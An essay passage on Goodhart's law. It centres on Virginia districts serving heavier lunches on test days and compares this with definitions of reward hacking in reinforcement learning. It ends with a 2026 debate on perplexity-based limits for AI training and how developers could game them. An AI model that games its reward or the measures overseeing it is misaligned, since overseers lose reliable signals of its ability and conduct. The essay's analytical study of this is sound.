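*Causal* Goodhart occurs when somebody acts on the proxy in a way that changes its connection to the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case, a teacher raises pupils' grades by altering them, which teaches the pupils nothing. A higher-calorie lunch also raises scores without added learning, but it does so by helping pupils concentrate.

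*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party whose goals differ from the first's, though the two need not be hostile. The state wanted pupils to learn, while a threatened district also wanted to get its schools out of trouble.

The lunch case is both causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant call this combination a "normal cobra effect", after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The regulator attaches a reward or penalty to the proxy, so the other party starts to care about it:

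new goal = old goal + proxy

The regulated party then looks for a cause of the proxy that the regulator ignored or assumed would stay constant, and changes it. A test score depends on what a pupil knows, but also on sleep, nerves, food and luck. These other causes barely distort comparisons as long as they are similar across schools and years. If a district improves one of them just for the test, scores rise while pupils' knowledge stays the same.

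Lunches could only slightly weaken the link between pass rates and learning, however, so "collapse" is too strong a word. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pass rates would otherwise match learning perfectly, with a standard deviation of 15 points across schools, and that lunch raises pass rates by five points at the weakest fifth of schools. The correlation between pass rates and learning would still be above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Almost all the misjudged schools would be those near the 70 percent line.

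### Hungry pupils and accurate scores

An invented school, School A, has 100 fifth graders. On an ordinary day, 66 of them would pass mathematics and five others would miss the pass mark by one question. After a higher-calorie lunch, those five concentrate slightly better and each get one more question right. Now 71 pupils pass and the school's pass rate clears 70 percent, but no pupil has learned any more mathematics.

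But perhaps the five pupils knew the material and would have failed only because they were hungry. In that case, 71 pupils knew enough to pass, the ordinary result of 66 was too low, and the lunch corrected it. The lunch would then be like repairing a school's heating before a January test, which few people would call gaming.

This objection mostly succeeds for a single school. The lunch would still count as gaming, because students learned nothing from it. But the pass rate would reflect students' learning more accurately than before, which is the opposite of what Goodhart's law predicts.

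The same problem arises when the state compares schools. A hypothetical School B also has 100 fifth graders but serves its usual lunch on test day. If hunger is the explanation, we can assume that School B also has five pupils who know the material but are too hungry to pass.

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Would pass after the usual lunch | 66 | 69 |
| Lunch on test day | Heavier | Usual |
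| Reported passes | 71 | 69 |
| Know enough, if food gives a temporary boost | 66 | 69 |
| Know enough, if hunger hides knowledge | 71 | 74 |

School B's pupils know more under either explanation, but School A has the better result and is the only one to clear 70 percent. Comparisons between years mislead in the same way. If School A had 66 passes last year and has changed only its lunches since, its rise to 71 still looks like better teaching.

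If every school served the heavier lunch at every test, scores would not be distorted under the hunger explanation. If the lunch instead gave students a temporary boost, the ranking of schools would still be roughly right, but the 70 percent standard would be easier to meet than the state intended.

Telling the two explanations apart would take new evidence, such as which pupils gained from the extra calories. If hunger was the problem, the gains should be largest among pupils who had missed breakfast or had too little food at home. If the calories gave a general boost, pupils who had eaten well should also gain. Giving the pupils a second test after a usual lunch, with nothing depending on the result, would not help, because both explanations predict that the five pupils would fail again.

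A researcher could also give some classes the heavier lunch at random and follow the pupils in all the classes into the next school year. Test scores from the classes with heavier lunches should predict later schoolwork better than scores from the other classes if hunger had kept pupils from showing what they knew, but not if the food had simply raised everyone's scores for an afternoon. Figlio and Winicki could not do either, since they had pass rates for whole schools, not results for individual pupils.

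### Definitions that require harm

AI researchers have proposed stricter definitions of what it means for a proxy to fail. Most concern reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. Designers can rarely express everything they want as a number, so the reward is usually a proxy for the true reward, a score that would capture their goal exactly.

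Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies, which are ways of choosing actions. They call a proxy *hackable* if there is some pair of policies, π and π′, for which

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

Here proxy(π) and true(π) are the total rewards that policy π can expect to earn. Moving from π to π′ counts as reward hacking only if it raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that a rise in one with no change in the other does not count. In the invented school, the pass rate rises and the pupils' learning stays the same, so the heavier lunch is not reward hacking in this sense.

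Yet the pass rate itself is hackable, because the definition requires only that a harmful switch be possible. A school could stop teaching its best pupils and use the time to drill those near the passing mark, which might raise its pass rate but reduce total learning.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot cleaning a house with three equally important rooms. If the robot is rewarded for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a choice of rooms that earns more reward never leaves the house dirtier. But if it is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning just the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it leaves more of the house dirty. A proxy can safely omit something only if the omitted part never outweighs what the proxy counts.

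This is a very demanding standard. Laidlaw and colleagues object in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that a proxy meets it only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. They propose comparing the result with a reference policy instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives their condition as

true(best policy for the proxy) < true(reference policy)

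The proxy must also have been reasonable to begin with, meaning that it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. For Virginia, a natural reference is how schools behaved before accreditation depended on the tests. For the case to qualify, pupils would have to have learned less after that change than before it, and lunch menus are not evidence that they did.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define "Goodharting" as a rise and then a fall in the true reward as optimization of the proxy gets stronger. They trained programs in small artificial environments, such as grids with rewards on certain squares, and varied how strongly the training pursued the proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The figure is weak evidence about schools, because the researchers made their proxies by blending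 the true reward with another random one, but it does show that optimizing an imperfect proxy need not cause harm. Finding such a curve in Virginia would require a separate measure of learning at several levels of pressure, which the lunch study lacks.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) draws the distinction that best fits this case. Pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal under the paper's *weak* Goodhart's law and harmful under the *strong* version. The paper proves that which version applies depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. The lunches look like the weak version, because food can probably add only a few correct answers to a pupil's score, however much the school serves, and so can open only a small gap.

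Heavier lunches could have harmed pupils indirectly by lifting a school out of the warning category, because its pupils would then lose any benefit the academic review might have brought. Nobody has shown that this happened.

### Citations and retellings

Most of the study's readers seem to be economists. The economics index RePEc lists about 70 works that cite it. Judging by their titles, roughly a third are about food or child nutrition, and many of the others are about school accountability or paying teachers for results. The second group includes Derek Neal's *The Design of Performance Pay in Education* and an experiment on teachers' pay in India by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman. One would expect works in this group to cite the lunches as an example of gaming, though titles alone are not enough to confirm that. Farasat Bokhari and Helen Schneider's paper on school accountability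 laws and the use of psychostimulants is perhaps the closest in subject, since a drug could also change how a pupil performs without adding to the pupil's knowledge.

Writers on AI often take examples from education, but they tend to choose cases other than the Virginia lunches. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who alters grades, Karwowski and colleagues mention in their introduction that students may cheat when enough depends on an exam, and Skalse and colleagues mention universities that reject the best-qualified applicants to look more selective. The lunches do not seem to be a standard example in AI writing or in books about metrics, though an economics index would miss much of both literatures.

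Popular retellings have changed the story in ways that affect what it illustrates. If the lunches had been "more nutritious", as Tes first put it, the obvious lesson would be to serve them all year, and Persaud's column ends by asking what a longer-term improvement could do for poor children. Extra calories on three days are a much better example of gaming. Persaud also wrote that some schools "routinely" alter their lunches, but the study covers a single round of tests.

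The NBER summary begins with schools losing federal money over poor test results. That emphasis is understandable, since the working paper itself opens with the federal law, but readers could easily conclude that districts changed their lunches to protect their funding. The menus are older than that law. Education Week used the phrase "feeding to the test", a play on "teaching to the test". Unlike a lunch, though, teaching aimed at a test can still leave pupils knowing more.

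### What carries over to other proxies

If the districts acted on purpose, the case suggests that people under pressure to raise a number may do so in a way the measure's designers were not watching. Virginia's accreditation rules dealt with lessons and tests, but the districts added calories to school lunches. Anyone who tries to list the ways of gaming a measure in advance will probably miss some.

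The case is a poor example of a proxy and a goal diverging further and further. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. This could not happen with lunches, because extra calories stop raising the pass rate once the few pupils near the pass mark have passed. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the danger depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is why they consider Goodhart effects especially important for AI. A food service director who adjusts three menus a year puts very little power into optimizing pass rates.

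The case does not show that targets never help. Figlio and Winicki conclude that score gains under accountability "may in part be artifacts of manipulation", so some of the gains may be real. Pupils in the threatened districts may have learned more because of the tests, even if their schools also changed the menu.

A recent dispute over how to limit AI raises the same issues. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He suggested basing the limits on perplexity, among other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it would serve as a proxy for capability because a lower number usually means a more capable model.

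Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for the rival company Anthropic that perplexity is easy to game, because a developer can change the number by changing the training setup or the format of the evaluation. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. As with the lunches, the score changes while the ability it is meant to measure hardly does, but here the developer wants a worse score. Larsen and colleagues worry more about subtler tricks, since they think auditors would easily catch this one.

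Kaplan also objects that perplexity misses gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned to predict text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on the index, while o3 had a higher loss, about 0.902, but scored 149. A limit on loss alone could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. No such limit existed when OpenAI built these models, so it was not gaming one. Developers could later exploit this gap between loss and capability, whereas the Virginia districts were already under pressure when they planned their menus.

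Some people who expect a measure to be gamed still see value in it. Manheim, commenting on his own post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), thought perplexity harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer sabotaged it. He agreed that a limit on this stage of training alone would be insufficient. Larsen and colleagues favor the limit despite its flaws because they expect that people would notice blatant gaming and could then improve the standard. Virginia could similarly have kept the tests and asked districts not to change their menus in test weeks.
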